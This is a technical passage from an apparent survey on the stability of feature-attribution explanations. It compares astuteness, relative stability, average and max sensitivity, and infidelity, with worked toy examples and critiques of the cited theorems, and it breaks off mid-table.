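Khan, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions*, replaced the maximum with a probability. They set a limit $\lambda$ on the ratio and measure how often pairs of nearby inputs stay within it. The astuteness of an explanation function is

$$A_{r,\lambda}(E)=\Pr\big(\|E(x)-E(x')\|\le\lambda\|x-x'\|\;\big|\;\|x-x'\|\le r\big),$$

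with both $x$ and $x'$ drawn from the data distribution. Higher is better, 1 is the maximum, and the score describes a whole dataset instead of one input. For the gradient of $\max(0,x)$ with evenly spread inputs and $r=0.1$, only pairs on opposite sides of zero can break the limit. Astuteness is then 0.974 for $\lambda=10$ and 0.994 for $\lambda=20$, although the expected local stability is infinite.

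Khan and colleagues connect astuteness to the smoothness of the model. They call $f$ probabilistically Lipschitz with constant $L$ if $|f(x)-f(x')|\le L\|x-x'\|$ holds with probability at least $1-\alpha$ for pairs within distance $r$. Their theorem states that SHAP then has an astuteness of at least $1-\beta$ at

$$\lambda=2D^{1/p}L,$$

where $D$ is the number of features, $p$ identifies the norm ($p=2$ for Euclidean distance) and $\beta$ is at least as large as $\alpha$. So the less steep the model, the tighter the limit that its SHAP attributions satisfy.

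The proof compares the SHAP score of one feature at $x$ and $x'$. The score is a weighted average of differences between the model's output with the feature present and its output with the feature set to zero. The average is taken over different choices of which other features are also set to zero. Setting the same features to zero in $x$ and $x'$ cannot increase the distance between them, so each output changes by at most $L\|x-x'\|$, provided the model's limit $L$ also holds for these modified inputs. The weights sum to 1, so the score changes by at most $2L\|x-x'\|$. Combining the $D$ scores into one vector multiplies the bound by at most $D^{1/p}$.

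The theorem needs the stronger assumption that the limit on the model's slope also holds at masked inputs (those with some features set to zero). Khan and colleagues state that $\beta$ approaches $\alpha$ if such inputs are very rare in the data, but SHAP evaluates the model at masked inputs however rare they are. Suppose that both features always lie between 1 and 2 in the data and that the model returns 0 throughout this range, but that $f(x_1,0)=Kx_1$ and $f(0,x_2)=0$. The model is flat on real data, so $\alpha=0$ for any $L$. Yet SHAP gives the first feature a score of $Kx_1/2$, which changes arbitrarily fast if $K$ is large enough.

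The same paper has a theorem for methods that remove one feature at a time, such as occlusion, with the same $\lambda$ and the same assumption. A third theorem covers RISE, which scores a feature by the model's average output over random masks that keep that feature. For RISE, $\lambda$ is $D^{1/p}L$, and the proof requires the model to satisfy its limit for every pair.

The experiments support the link between smooth models and stable attributions. Khan and colleagues trained a four-layer network with a strict limit, a loose limit or no limit on its steepness. For SHAP, RISE and CXPlain (another removal method), astuteness reached 1 at a smaller $\lambda$ when the limit was stricter. In a separate test, they compared the guaranteed astuteness with the observed value for 84 combinations of dataset, model and method. The guarantee held every time, but the average gap ranged from 0.003 to 0.761,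 so the guaranteed value was often far too low. For this test, they set $r$ to the median distance between training points, which counts about half of all pairs as nearby and is hard to reconcile with the reason for choosing a local condition.

Assumptions about the model's slope can't guarantee stable attributions if the attribution method itself introduces jumps. Khan and colleagues note that LIME for tabular data can sort each feature into bins before fitting its linear model. Two inputs in the same bins then get the same explanation, while two almost identical inputs on either side of a bin edge may get completely different ones.

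### Normalised astuteness

Astuteness depends on $\lambda$, and there is no obvious value to choose. Simpson, Millar and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Lipschitzness and The Stable Rank for Comparing Explanation Models*, proposed normalised astuteness to avoid the choice. They increase $\lambda$ until astuteness reaches 1, divide the $\lambda$ axis by the final $\lambda$, and take the area under the resulting curve. They wanted a measure that is bounded, gives one number for a whole dataset, does not depend on which other methods are compared, and has no setting except the radius. The local Lipschitz estimate fails the first two requirements.

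However, the area does not measure what they intended. Let $R$ be the ratio for a randomly drawn nearby pair. Astuteness at $\lambda$ is the probability that $R\le\lambda$, and it reaches 1 at the largest ratio, $R_{\max}$. The area under this curve before rescaling is $R_{\max}-\mathbb E[R]$, so

$$\text{normalised astuteness}=1-\frac{\mathbb E[R]}{R_{\max}}.$$

The score therefore depends only on how the average ratio compares with the largest. For the gradient of $x_1x_2$, every pair has a ratio of 1, so the mean equals the maximum and the score is 0, the worst possible. A method with the same average but one pair with a ratio of 100 scores 0.99, so making the worst pair worse raises the score. A score near 1 only means that the largest ratio is far above the average, although Simpson and colleagues take a score of 1 to mean perfect robustness.

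They compared the measure with two others for a two-layer network trained on the XOR problem, in which each class occupies two opposite quadrants of a square. One of the others is the mean of the ratio over a neighbourhood. They call it average sensitivity, though that term usually means the mean distance between attributions.

| Measure | Better if | Integrated gradients | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
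| Normalised astuteness | higher | 0.697 | 0.782 |
| Local Lipschitz estimate (mean over inputs) | lower | 1.195 | 0.041 |
| Mean ratio (mean over inputs) | lower | 0.910 | 0.756 |

All three measures favour SHAP, but the numbers are inconsistent. The SHAP column implies that the largest ratio in a neighbourhood is smaller than the mean ratio in the same neighbourhood, which is impossible. The paper's text also gives different values for normalised astuteness, 0.794 for integrated gradients and 0.990 for SHAP. The agreement between the measures is therefore weak evidence that they are interchangeable.

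Simpson and colleagues also derived astuteness guarantees for integrated gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad. The value of $\lambda$ in each guarantee has the smallest distance between any two inputs in its denominator. For continuous data this distance is zero, so the guarantees place no limit on how much the attributions can change.

### Relative stability: other denominators

Dividing by the distance between inputs assumes that the model treats nearby inputs alike. Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, object that an explanation ought to change when the model's behaviour changes, even if the input hardly does. They proposed three relative measures. The first, relative input stability, is

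$$\max_z\frac{\left\|\dfrac{E(x)-E(z)}{E(x)}\right\|_p}{\max\left(\left\|\dfrac{x-z}{x}\right\|_p,\;\epsilon_{\min}\right)},$$

where the divisions inside the norms are feature by feature and $\epsilon_{\min}$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Only neighbours with the same predicted label count, and lower is again better. The numerator is the same in all three measures. It uses the percentage change in each score so that methods with very different scales become comparable.

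| Measure | Denominator | What it corrects |
|---|---|---|
| Relative input stability | Percentage change in the input | The units of the input features |
| Relative representation stability | Percentage change in an internal representation, such as a hidden layer | Neighbours that get the same label by a different internal route |
| Relative output stability | Change in the logits, the output scores before conversion to probabilities | Changes in the model's behaviour when its internals are not accessible |

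Agarwal and colleagues motivate the second measure with a small network that separates two rings of points. Some perturbed inputs keep the label of the original, but their hidden-layer representations are closer to those of the other class. A large change in the attribution may then be correct, and dividing it by the large change in the representation lowers the score. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's self-explaining networks similarly limit the change in the attribution relative to the change in higher-level concepts.

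Percentage changes solve the problem of units but exaggerate changes in scores near zero. If an attribution changes from $(5,\,0.001)$ to $(5,\,0.011)$, the second score rises by 1,000% and the numerator is 10, although the feature is negligible before and after. If it changes from $(5,\,0.001)$ to $(10,\,0.001)$, the numerator is only 1. The denominators have a similar weakness, since the percentage change of a black pixel with value zero is undefined.

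None of the three denominators removes the ReLU problem either. Two points on opposite sides of a ReLU boundary can be arbitrarily close in input, pre-ReLU hidden values and output, while their gradients differ by a fixed amount. The constant $\epsilon_{\min}$ keeps the score finite, so near a boundary the score depends directly on $\epsilon_{\min}$.

Agarwal and colleagues tested six attribution methods and a random control on three datasets: German credit applications, COMPAS and Adult, which contains US census records. They generated 50 perturbed copies of each of 100 test points. SmoothGrad was the most stable method on average by the representation and output measures, by a margin they reported as 12.7%, but no method was completely stable. Relative input stability had lower medians than the other two measures for every method. The three measures have different denominators, so the lower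 medians do not show that attributions are more stable with respect to the input.

They also claim that relative input stability is always less than $L_1\lambda_1$ times relative representation stability, where $L_1$ is the Lipschitz constant of the hidden layer, $h_1(x)$ is the representation and $\lambda_1=\|h_1(x)\|/\|x\|$. This bound is false in general, although their experiments never violated it. If a model has one feature and its hidden layer halves it, the two measures are equal, because halving a number does not affect its percentage changes. But $L_1=\lambda_1=\tfrac12$, so the bound would require relative input stability to be less than a quarter of relative representation stability.

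The choice between these metrics can change which method looks more robust. Khan and colleagues compared the astuteness of LIME and SHAP, measured as the area under the astuteness curve for $\lambda$ between 0.1 and 1.1, with published values of relative input stability. They used four tabular datasets, with a neural network and a logistic regression for each. The two measures favoured the same method in five of the eight cases. LIME had the higher astuteness on all four datasets for the neural networks, but SHAP did on three of the four for logistic regression.

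## Average sensitivity, and how the three metrics can disagree

Max-sensitivity and local stability each depend on a single neighbour, the one where the attribution changes most in total or per unit of distance. Average sensitivity depends on all of them. Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, defined it as the expected distance between the attribution at $x$ and the attribution at a random neighbour $z$:

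$$\mathrm{SENS}_{\mathrm{avg}}(E,f,x,r)=\mathbb E_{z\sim P_x}\big[\|E(z)-E(x)\|\;\big|\;z\in\mathcal N_r(x)\big],$$

where $P_x$ is a probability distribution centred at $x$ and $\mathcal N_r(x)$ is the neighbourhood. Lower is better. For the gradient of $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1x_2$, which moves exactly as far as the input does, the score is the mean distance of the neighbours from $x$. If $P_x$ is uniform on a disc of radius $r$, that is $\frac23r$, compared with a max-sensitivity of $r$.

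The paper's formula integrates the distance over the neighbourhood, weighted by $P_x$, but does not divide by the neighbourhood's total probability. Taken literally, it would make an input look less sensitive just because it had few neighbours. If only a tenth of $P_x$ lay inside the neighbourhood, the score would be a tenth of the mean change. Bhatt and colleagues used an ordinary mean over neighbours in their experiments, so they probably intended the version with the division.

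### Real records with the same output

Their neighbourhood is

$$\mathcal N_r(x)=\{z\in X:\ \rho(x,z)\le r,\ f(z)=f(x)\},$$

where $X$ is a dataset and $\rho$ a distance between inputs. As in the data-point version of local stability, only real records count.

The condition $f(z)=f(x)$ makes sense only if $f$ returns a label, because two records rarely have exactly the same continuous score. Bhatt and colleagues restrict themselves to classification, but they also assume that $f$ is differentiable, which is not true of a function that jumps between labels. In practice, the condition means that $z$ must have the same predicted class as $x$.

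To see what this excludes, suppose a lender's model computes a linear score $w^\top x+b$ and approves an application if the score is positive. A gradient attribution for the predicted class is $w$ for an approved applicant and $-w$ for a rejected one. Two applicants on either side of the threshold may be almost identical, yet their attributions are $2\|w\|$ apart, the greatest possible distance between vectors of that length. Both explanations are correct, but without the condition all three metrics would indicate severe instability near the threshold, whereas with it they are all zero.

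Bhatt and colleagues justify low sensitivity with an idea from the philosophy of science, that an explanation should vary in proportion to changes in the system it explains. A change of label is clearly such a change, but the system can also change while the label stays the same, as in Agarwal and colleagues' example of neighbours that reach the same label by different internal routes. The same-label condition therefore removes only some of the neighbours for which a different attribution would be right. It also makes the neighbourhood depend on the model, so a comparison between two models may use different neighbours for each.

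The condition also excludes a security problem. Huang and colleagues searched for neighbours that the model labels differently from the original image but whose attributions are as close as possible to the original's. For models with ordinary training, the highest correlation they found between the two attributions averaged 0.93 on MNIST, 0.85 on CIFAR-10 and 0.86 on CelebA. They treat anything above 0.6 as consistent. Random noise almost never produces such a neighbour (the typical share on MNIST was about 2 in $10^{14}$), but an attacker can search for one. A user who checks the attribution map for signs of tampering would probably notice nothing.

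Dropping the same-output condition would not expose this attack, which requires a separate test to detect. A neighbour whose attribution has barely changed contributes a distance close to zero, so including it could only lower the average and would rarely affect the other two scores. An unchanged map is also not always wrong. In the lender's model, a map of absolute values is the same for $w$ and $-w$ because the same features determine both outcomes.

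### What the mean hides and what it gains

The gradient of $\max(0,x)$, which jumps by 1 at zero, shows how the average differs from the other two metrics. Let $r=0.1$, let $P_x$ be uniform, and leave out the same-output condition. For $x$ between $-0.1$ and $0$, the average sensitivity equals the share of the neighbourhood that lies beyond the jump,

$$\frac{0.1-|x|}{0.2}.$$

Average sensitivity is 0.05 at $x=-0.09$ and rises steadily towards 0.5 as $x$ approaches zero, so it reflects how close the jump is but stays finite. Over the same range, max-sensitivity stays at 1 and local stability grows without limit.

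However, a score of 0.05 does not imply a jump, since an attribution that changes by exactly 0.05 at every neighbour has the same average. The average only limits how common large changes can be. By Markov's inequality, the share of neighbours at which the attribution changes by $t$ or more is at most the average divided by $t$, so with an average of 0.05, at most 10% of neighbours have a change of 0.5 or more. The largest change can be any size, since a change of 1,000 at one neighbour in 20,000 and none at the others also averages 0.05.

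However, the average is much easier to estimate than the maximum. A sampled maximum is almost always below the true maximum, but the mean of a random sample is correct on average for any sample size. Its standard error is $\sigma/\sqrt n$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the distances and $n$ is the number of samples. Attributions of unit length are at most 2 apart, so $\sigma$ is at most 1 and the standard error is at most $1/\sqrt n$, regardless of the number of features.

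At $x=-0.09$ in the example, $\sigma$ is about 0.22, so 50 samples give a standard error of 0.03. For a single input, that is large compared with the average sensitivity of 0.05. But the estimate is unbiased, so its errors tend to cancel when the evaluator averages over inputs. With 50 such inputs, the standard error falls to about 0.004. Averaging over inputs does not correct sampled maxima that are too low for every input.

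The mean also depends less than the maximum on any one neighbour. If attributions have unit length, replacing one of 50 sampled attributions changes the mean by at most 0.04, but can raise the maximum from 0 to 2.

### Why the three scores form a chain

If all three metrics use the same neighbourhood, norms and attribution scale, then for every explanation function

$$\mathrm{SENS}_{\mathrm{avg}}\;\le\;\mathrm{SENS}_{\max}\;\le\;r\,\hat L(x).$$

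The first inequality holds because $\|E(z)-E(x)\|\le\mathrm{SENS}_{\max}$ at every neighbour $z$, so the average of these changes is also at most $\mathrm{SENS}_{\max}$. Yeh and colleagues point out the second inequality, which holds because each change is at most $\hat L(x)$ times the neighbour's distance from $x$, and that distance is at most $r$. Averaging the limits before replacing each distance with $r$ gives a tighter limit on average sensitivity, $\hat L(x)$ times the neighbours' mean distance from $x$.

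The inequalities can fail without these conditions. If an evaluator draws $z$ from a Gaussian without truncating it at $r$, some samples fall outside the neighbourhood, and the average can exceed the maximum. If the neighbourhood is an $L_\infty$ box but the ratio uses Euclidean distance, as in the 2018 experiments of Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, a neighbour can be $r\sqrt D$ away, so the last term becomes $r\sqrt D\,\hat L(x)$. When the conditions hold, the inequalities can be used to check published numbers, since an average above the corresponding maximum must be a mistake.

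The chain orders the three scores of a single explanation, so it does not generally show which of two explanations is more robust. If $r\hat L(x)$ is low, the other two scores must also be low, but max-sensitivity and $r\hat L(x)$ can both be high when average sensitivity is low. The chain settles a comparison only when $r\hat L(x)$ for one explanation is below the average sensitivity of the other, in which case the first explanation is more robust by all three metrics.

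### Three explanations and three winners

Consider three explanations of a model with one feature, so that each attribution is a single number. Let $r=0.1$, let $P_x$ be uniform between $x-0.1$ and $x+0.1$, and assume that every neighbour has the same label as $x$.

- A is constant except for a jump of 1 at a distance of 0.09 from $x$, on one side only.
- B changes linearly with slope 6.
- C is constant except for a jump of 0.2 at a distance of 0.01, also on one side only.

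A behaves like the gradient of $\max(0,x)$ at $x=-0.09$, which changes by 1 in 5% of the neighbourhood, so its average sensitivity is 0.05. B's attribution changes by 6 times the distance from $x$, and the mean distance is 0.05, so its average sensitivity is 0.3. C's attribution changes by 0.2 in 45% of the neighbourhood (a length of 0.09 out of 0.2), so its average sensitivity is $0.45\times0.2=0.09$. For local stability, the largest ratio of change to distance for A and C is just beyond the jump, where it is $1/0.09\approx11.1$ and $0.2/0.01=20$ respectively.

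| Explanation | Average sensitivity | Max-sensitivity | Local stability | $r\hat L(x)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | **0.05** | 1 | 11.1 | 1.11 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.6 | **6** | 0.6 |
| C | 0.09 | **0.2** | 20 | 2 |

Every row satisfies the chain, yet A has the best average sensitivity, B the best local stability and C the best max-sensitivity. A majority vote among the metrics doesn't pick a winner either, because C beats B on two of the three, B beats A on two, and A beats C on two, a cycle known in voting theory as Condorcet's paradox.

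Small changes to the radius affect which of the three scores best. If the radius is 0.12 instead of 0.1, more of the neighbourhood lies beyond A's jump, and A's average sensitivity rises to 0.125. C's average is then the lowest of the three, at 0.092. If the radius is 0.08, the neighbourhood doesn't reach A's jump, and A scores zero on every metric.

Squaring the distances before averaging also changes the result, because it gives large changes more weight. The mean squared changes are 0.05 for A, 0.12 for B and 0.018 for C, so C has the lowest score instead of A. Tadesse and colleagues use squared distances in their average-difference loss, so minimising it is not the same as minimising average sensitivity.

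Average sensitivity also depends on the number of features. Suppose the same three patterns occur along one direction of a 784-dimensional input, with $P_x$ uniform on a Euclidean ball of radius 0.1. Max-sensitivity and local stability stay the same, but a random neighbour now differs very little from $x$ in that direction, so average sensitivity falls to practically zero for A, about 0.017 for B and about 0.0005 for C. B's max-sensitivity is twice its average sensitivity with one feature and 35 times with 784.

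### Matching the metric to the use

Max-sensitivity suits settings with an adversary, because an attacker can choose the worst neighbour. A's bad neighbours make up only 5% of the interval, but the attacker can pick one of them and change A by 1, whereas C can be changed by no more than 0.2. This holds only if the maximum is found by a thorough search or bounded from above, rather than estimated from a small random sample.

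Local stability is appropriate for comparing neighbours at unequal distances. A loan officer might compare an applicant with one who is 0.01 away and another who is 0.1 away, and expect the closer pair to have more similar explanations. With B they do, because the explanation changes by 0.06 for the closer neighbour and 0.6 for the other. If both neighbours are beyond C's jump, C's explanation changes by 0.2 for each, even though one is a near-duplicate. However, B's explanation changes more than C's at most distances.

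The case for average sensitivity is strong in typical use, where small input errors arise by accident. A user of A would see exactly the same attribution for 95% of the neighbours. But $P_x$ has to resemble the errors that occur in practice, and uniform noise on every pixel is a poor model of a badly positioned scan.

Using the average also means treating harm as proportional to the change, which is often wrong because a user may ignore any change below some threshold. If changes matter only above 0.1, the share of neighbours with a harmful change is 5% for A, 83% for B and 45% for C. At a threshold of 0.5, the shares are 5%, 17% and zero, which makes C the best choice. When a threshold is known, the share above it is more informative than the mean. Huang and colleagues estimate a measure of this kind, the probability that a neighbour has the same label but a correlation below 0.4.

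*Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (2025) draws a similar distinction for a different kind of perturbation. It treats an attribution as a selection of features and considers whether the model's prediction changes when up to $r$ more features are added. Hard stability requires that no such addition change the prediction, while the stability rate is the probability that the prediction stays the same. In one example, LIME and SHAP selected largely the same parts of an image, but their stability rates at $r=2$ were very different.

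These matches between metrics and uses are based on argument, not user tests. Tadesse and colleagues cite a user study in which people reasoned better about hypothetical cases when given robust explanations than when given faithful ones. That finding supports robustness in general but does not help in choosing between a maximum, a ratio and a mean.

### How often the rankings differ in experiments

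Bhatt and colleagues measured both max-sensitivity and average sensitivity for six attribution methods. They trained small neural networks on the tabular datasets Adult, Iris (flower measurements) and MIMIC (intensive-care records, used to predict sepsis). For each test point, they found the training points within an $L_\infty$ radius of 2 for Adult, 0.2 for Iris and 4 for MIMIC, and took the maximum and the mean of the Euclidean distances between attributions. The table gives the two scores in thousandths, averaged over ten runs, with the maximum first. Shapley sampling estimates the same values as SHAP in a different way.

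| Method | Adult | Iris | MIMIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 60 / 54 | 310 / 287 | 6 / 5 |
| Shapley sampling | 191 / 168 | 477 / 345 | 83 / 81 |
| Gradient | 60 / 50 | 68 / 66 | 28 / 28 |
| Gradient times input | 86 / 71 | 298 / 279 | 77 / 50 |
| Integrated gradients | 19 / 17 | 495 / 462 | 19 / 15 |
| DeepLIFT | 74 / 74 | 850 / 820 | 135 / 111 |

Max-sensitivity and average sensitivity rank a pair of methods differently in only one of 45 comparisons across six methods and three datasets. On Adult, DeepLIFT has the lower max-sensitivity, but gradient times input has the lower average sensitivity. The choice of dataset affects the ranking far more than the choice of metric. Integrated gradients is the least sensitive method on Adult and the second most sensitive on Iris.

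This agreement may be partly due to how Bhatt and colleagues estimated the scores. In 15 of the 18 cases the maximum is less than 25% above the average, whereas for a linear change like B's it would be twice the average. The maximum and average are the same for a test point with a single neighbour, so the gaps may be small because most test points had only a few neighbours within the radius. In another experiment in the paper, which used different radii, SHAP's maximum was about four times its average on Adult (0.68 and 0.16) and more than five times on Iris (1.20 and 0.22).

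The Adult figures also show that raw sensitivity values are hard to interpret on their own. SHAP's max-sensitivity is 0.060 at a radius of 2 in the first experiment and 0.68 at a radius of 1 in the second, although a smaller radius cannot raise the maximum over the same records. The most likely reason is that the attributions were on different scales, since Bhatt and colleagues normalised them before the second experiment.

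Huang and colleagues found a sharper disagreement when they compared training methods. One method, gradient regularisation, adds a penalty for steep input gradients to the training loss. Their worst-case measure was the lowest correlation that a search could find between the attributions of an image and those of a neighbour with the same label. With the penalty, this correlation got slightly worse, falling from 0.02 to 0.01 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.08 to 0.06 on CelebA, though these differences are small enough to be noise in the search. Yet the typical share of neighbours with a correlation below 0.4 fell by a factor of about 23 on CIFAR-10 and about $10^{21}$ on CelebA. An evaluator who looked only at the worst case would have concluded that the penalty did not make attributions more robust on these two datasets.

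## What minimising sensitivity does to faithfulness

A lender could explain every decision with the same vector, which gives income a score of 1 and every other feature a score of 0. This attribution never changes, so its max-sensitivity, local stability and average sensitivity are all zero, whatever the model computes. The same is true of any other constant vector. Only constant attributions have zero max-sensitivity at every input, because the attribution can't change within the ball around each input, and a chain of overlapping balls connects any two inputs. Minimising sensitivity alone therefore always produces one of these uninformative vectors.

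A constant attribution is correct for a linear model, whose gradient is the same everywhere. For other models, the constant with the lowest gradient-matching loss is the mean gradient $\bar g$, and its loss is $\sum_n\|g_n-\bar g\|^2$. This loss grows as the gradient varies more between inputs.

Randomising some of a model's weights exposes a constant attribution, because that attribution stays the same. Yeh and colleagues ran this check on a ResNet-50 by randomising its last layer. The rank correlation between the maps before and after was 0.17 for the gradient and 0.10 for SmoothGrad, so the smoothed maps still depended on the model. The correlations between absolute values, which saliency maps usually show, were higher, at 0.57 for the gradient and 0.62 for SmoothGrad.

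### When the model itself changes sharply

Another objection to lowering sensitivity is that some attributions change quickly because the model does, so making them steadier makes them less accurate. For gradient matching, this conflict is unavoidable. Suppose that the gradients at two neighbours $x$ and $z$ are a distance $J$ apart, and that the attribution is within $e$ of the gradient at both. By the triangle inequality,

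$$\|E(z)-E(x)\|\ge J-2e.$$

The gradient of $\max(0,x)$ differs by $J=1$ between two neighbours on opposite sides of zero. An attribution that changes by only 0.2 between them must be wrong by at least 0.4 at one of them.

Infidelity is the mean squared error in using $I^\top E$ to predict how much the output drops under a perturbation $I$, where $E$ is the attribution. Keeping it low sets a similar limit. If the prediction is exact at two inputs, the attribution must change between them by at least the difference between the two drops in output, divided by $\|I\|$. Suppose that a credit model's risk score drops by 0.9 when one applicant's debt falls by 3 units, but stays the same when an almost identical applicant's debt falls by the same amount. Any attribution that predicts both results exactly must change by at least 0.3 between the two applicants.

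Yeh and colleagues reply that attributions are often much more sensitive than the model, and that an attribution with this excess sensitivity must be unfaithful somewhere nearby. Let $A$ be the largest mean change in the attribution's prediction within radius $r$,

$$A=\max_{\|u\|\le r}\mathbb E_I\big|I^\top E(x+u)-I^\top E(x)\big|.$$

Let $B$ be the largest change in the model's output within $r$ of $x$, and $B_I$ the largest mean change when the same small step starts from the perturbed input $x-I$. Then

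$$\max_{\|u\|\le r}\mathrm{INFD}(E,f,x+u)\ \ge\ \Big(\frac{A-B-B_I}{2}\Big)^2 .$$

To see why, we can compare $x$ with the neighbour at which the prediction changes by $A$. The actual drop is a difference between two outputs, so it changes by at most $B+B_I$. The mean absolute errors at the two inputs must therefore add up to at least $A-B-B_I$. At least one of them must be at least $(A-B-B_I)/2$, and squaring this gives the bound.

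A toy function of two features, $a$ and $b$, from the same paper illustrates the bound. For $a>b$, its output is continuous, but its gradient switches between $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ each time the gap $a-b$ passes a whole number. At $(20,\,11.9)$ the output is 16 and the gradient is $(1,0)$. At $(20,\,12.1)$ the output is 16.1 and the gradient is $(0,1)$. Raising $b$ by 4 adds 2 to the output at both points, but the gradient predicts a rise of 0 at the first and 4 at the second, so its infidelity is 4 at both. With $r=0.2$, the predicted rise changes by $A=4$ while the outputs change by at most 0.2, and the bound gives $(3.6/2)^2=3.24$. The vector $(0.5,\,0.5)$, which SmoothGrad approaches when it averages over a wide region, predicts a rise of exactly 2 at both points, so it has lower sensitivity and infidelity than the gradient.

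Gradient matching favours the gradient instead, since $(0.5,\,0.5)$ has a loss of 0.5 at both points and the gradient has none.

The lower bound does not fully answer the objection. The objection concerns models that are as erratic as their attributions, and for these $A-B-B_I$ is zero or negative, so the bound is useless. High max-sensitivity does not guarantee a large $A$ either. Yeh and colleagues prove only that $A$ is at most max-sensitivity times the mean length of $I$, although they treat $A$ and max-sensitivity as approximately interchangeable. For example, if every perturbation changes two features by equal amounts, an attribution can swing between $(5,-5)$ and $(-5,5)$ while its prediction stays at zero.

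### Two theorems on smoothing

Averaging attributions over nearby inputs is the obvious way to make them less sensitive. Write the smoothed attribution as

$$E_k(x)=\int E(z)\,k(x,z)\,dz,$$

where the weights $k(x,z)$ depend only on $z-x$ and add up to 1. Gaussian weights give SmoothGrad when $E$ is the gradient. Yeh and colleagues prove that

$$\mathrm{SENS}_{\max}(E_k,f,x,r)\le\int \mathrm{SENS}_{\max}(E,f,z,r)\,k(x,z)\,dz .$$

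When the input moves by $u$, the smoothed attribution changes by the weighted average of the changes $E(z+u)-E(z)$. The length of this average is at most the average length of the changes, and each length is at most the max-sensitivity at $z$. The same proof works for average sensitivity, and for local stability after dividing by $\|u\|$.

The theorem compares the smoothed attribution's sensitivity at $x$ with the original attribution's average sensitivity around $x$, which may be higher than the original's sensitivity at $x$. For example, averaging the gradient of $\max(0,x)$ uniformly over all points within 0.2 lowers its max-sensitivity at $x=-0.09$ from 1 to 0.25, with $r=0.1$. At $x=-0.11$, where the original max-sensitivity is 0 because the neighbourhood does not reach the gradient's jump at 0, averaging raises it to 0.25.

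Their other theorem concerns infidelity. Let $D_I(x)=f(x)-f(x-I)$ be the actual drop at $x$, and let $a_z=I^\top E(z)-D_I(x)$ be the error made by using a neighbour's attribution to predict it. With $z$ drawn according to $k$, define

$$C_1=\max_x\frac{\mathbb E_{I,z}\big[(D_I(z)-D_I(x))^2\big]}{\mathbb E_{I,z}[a_z^2]},\qquad C_2=\max_x\frac{\mathbb E_I\big[(\mathbb E_z a_z)^2\big]}{\mathbb E_{I,z}[a_z^2]} .$$

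$C_1$ is small if the model's behaviour varies little across the neighbourhood compared with the attribution's errors. $C_2$ is at most 1, and is small if errors from different neighbours have opposite signs and cancel. The theorem is

$$\mathrm{INFD}(E_k,f,x)\le\frac{C_2}{1-2\sqrt{C_1}}\int\mathrm{INFD}(E,f,z)\,k(x,z)\,dz .$$

In the toy function, raising $b$ by 4 always adds 2 to the output, so $C_1=0$. The gradient's errors are $2$ and $-2$ in nearly equal shares, so $C_2$ is close to zero and smoothing removes almost all the infidelity.

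Yeh and colleagues allow $C_1$ to be as large as $1/\sqrt2\approx0.71$, but the theorem is informative only below $1/4$. At $1/4$ the denominator is zero, and above that it is negative, so the upper bound on a mean squared error would be negative. Applying the triangle inequality to the root mean squared errors in the proof fixes this. It gives the factor $C_2/(1-\sqrt{C_1})^2$, which holds for every $C_1$ below 1 and is no larger than the original factor when $C_1$ is below $1/4$. Smoothing then guarantees an infidelity no higher than the local average whenever $\sqrt{C_1}+\sqrt{C_2}\le1$.

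### What happened on images

To test whether smoothing improves both scores in practice, the same researchers averaged each attribution over 200 random points within an $L_\infty$ distance of 0.2. They scaled attributions to unit length for max-sensitivity, as usual, and multiplied them by the single factor that minimised infidelity for the infidelity score, so overall size could not affect either score. The table shows both scores before and after smoothing, averaged over 50 images from each dataset.

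| Dataset and attribution | Max-sensitivity | Infidelity |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, gradient | 0.86 → 0.23 | 4.12 → 1.84 |
| MNIST, integrated gradients without the input factor | 0.77 → 0.22 | 2.75 → 1.52 |
| MNIST, gradient times input | 0.56 → 0.28 | 2.38 → 1.89 |
| CIFAR-10, gradient times input | 1.15 → 1.15 | 15.99 → 13.94 |
| CIFAR-10, integrated gradients | 1.08 → 0.90 | 16.03 → 15.90 |
| ImageNet, gradient times input | 1.16 → 0.59 | 0.25 → 0.24 |
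| ImageNet, integrated gradients | 0.93 → 0.48 | 0.24 → 0.23 |

The first two rows use different perturbations for infidelity from the rest, so in those rows only the values before and after smoothing can be compared. The max-sensitivity of gradient times input stayed at 1.15 on CIFAR-10 after smoothing, so Yeh and colleagues are not quite right that smoothing improved both measures for every method and dataset. One possible reason is the scaling to unit length, which the theorem does not cover. If the gradients in a neighbourhood nearly cancel, their average is a short vector, and scaling it up to unit length also magnifies the sampling error that remains after averaging 200 points. On ImageNet, sensitivity roughly halved but infidelity fell by only 0.01, which is too little to count as a real gain with 50 images.

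Across different methods, however, the most faithful attribution can be the least or the most sensitive, depending on the data and the model. On ImageNet, the attribution that minimised infidelity when random squares of the image were removed had an infidelity of 0.04, far below the rest, but also the highest max-sensitivity, 1.33. On MNIST, the same method had both the lowest infidelity and the lowest max-sensitivity.

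Faithfulness also depends on the amount of smoothing. When Yeh and colleagues increased the smoothing radius from 0.1 to 2.0 on MNIST, sensitivity kept falling, but infidelity fell at first and then gradually rose. Someone who chose the radius by sensitivity alone would always choose the widest, even though infidelity is lower at a smaller radius.

Even a real improvement in infidelity may not help users. In the bird-and-frog study, smoothing lowered the gradient's infidelity from 0.55 to 0.38, but participants still did no better than chance.

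### Gaussian smoothing of three functions

Simple functions show exactly what smoothing does to a gradient. Let $\xi$ be Gaussian noise with mean zero and standard deviation $\delta$, and let SmoothGrad use so many samples that it returns the expected value $\mathbb E[f'(x+\xi)]$. For $f(x)=x^3$, the gradient is $3x^2$ and

$$\mathbb E[3(x+\xi)^2]=3x^2+3\delta^2 .$$

For the other two functions, the calculation uses $\mathbb E[\cos\xi]=e^{-\delta^2/2}$ and $\mathbb E[e^{\xi}]=e^{\delta^2/2}$.

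| Function | Gradient | After smoothing | All three sensitivity metrics | Gradient-matching loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x^3$ | $3x^2$ | $3x^2+3\delta^2$ | unchanged | $9\delta^4$ |
| $\sin x$ | $\cos x$ | $e^{-\delta^2/2}\cos x$ | multiplied by $e^{-\delta^2/2}$ | $(1-e^{-\delta^2/2})^2\cos^2x$ |
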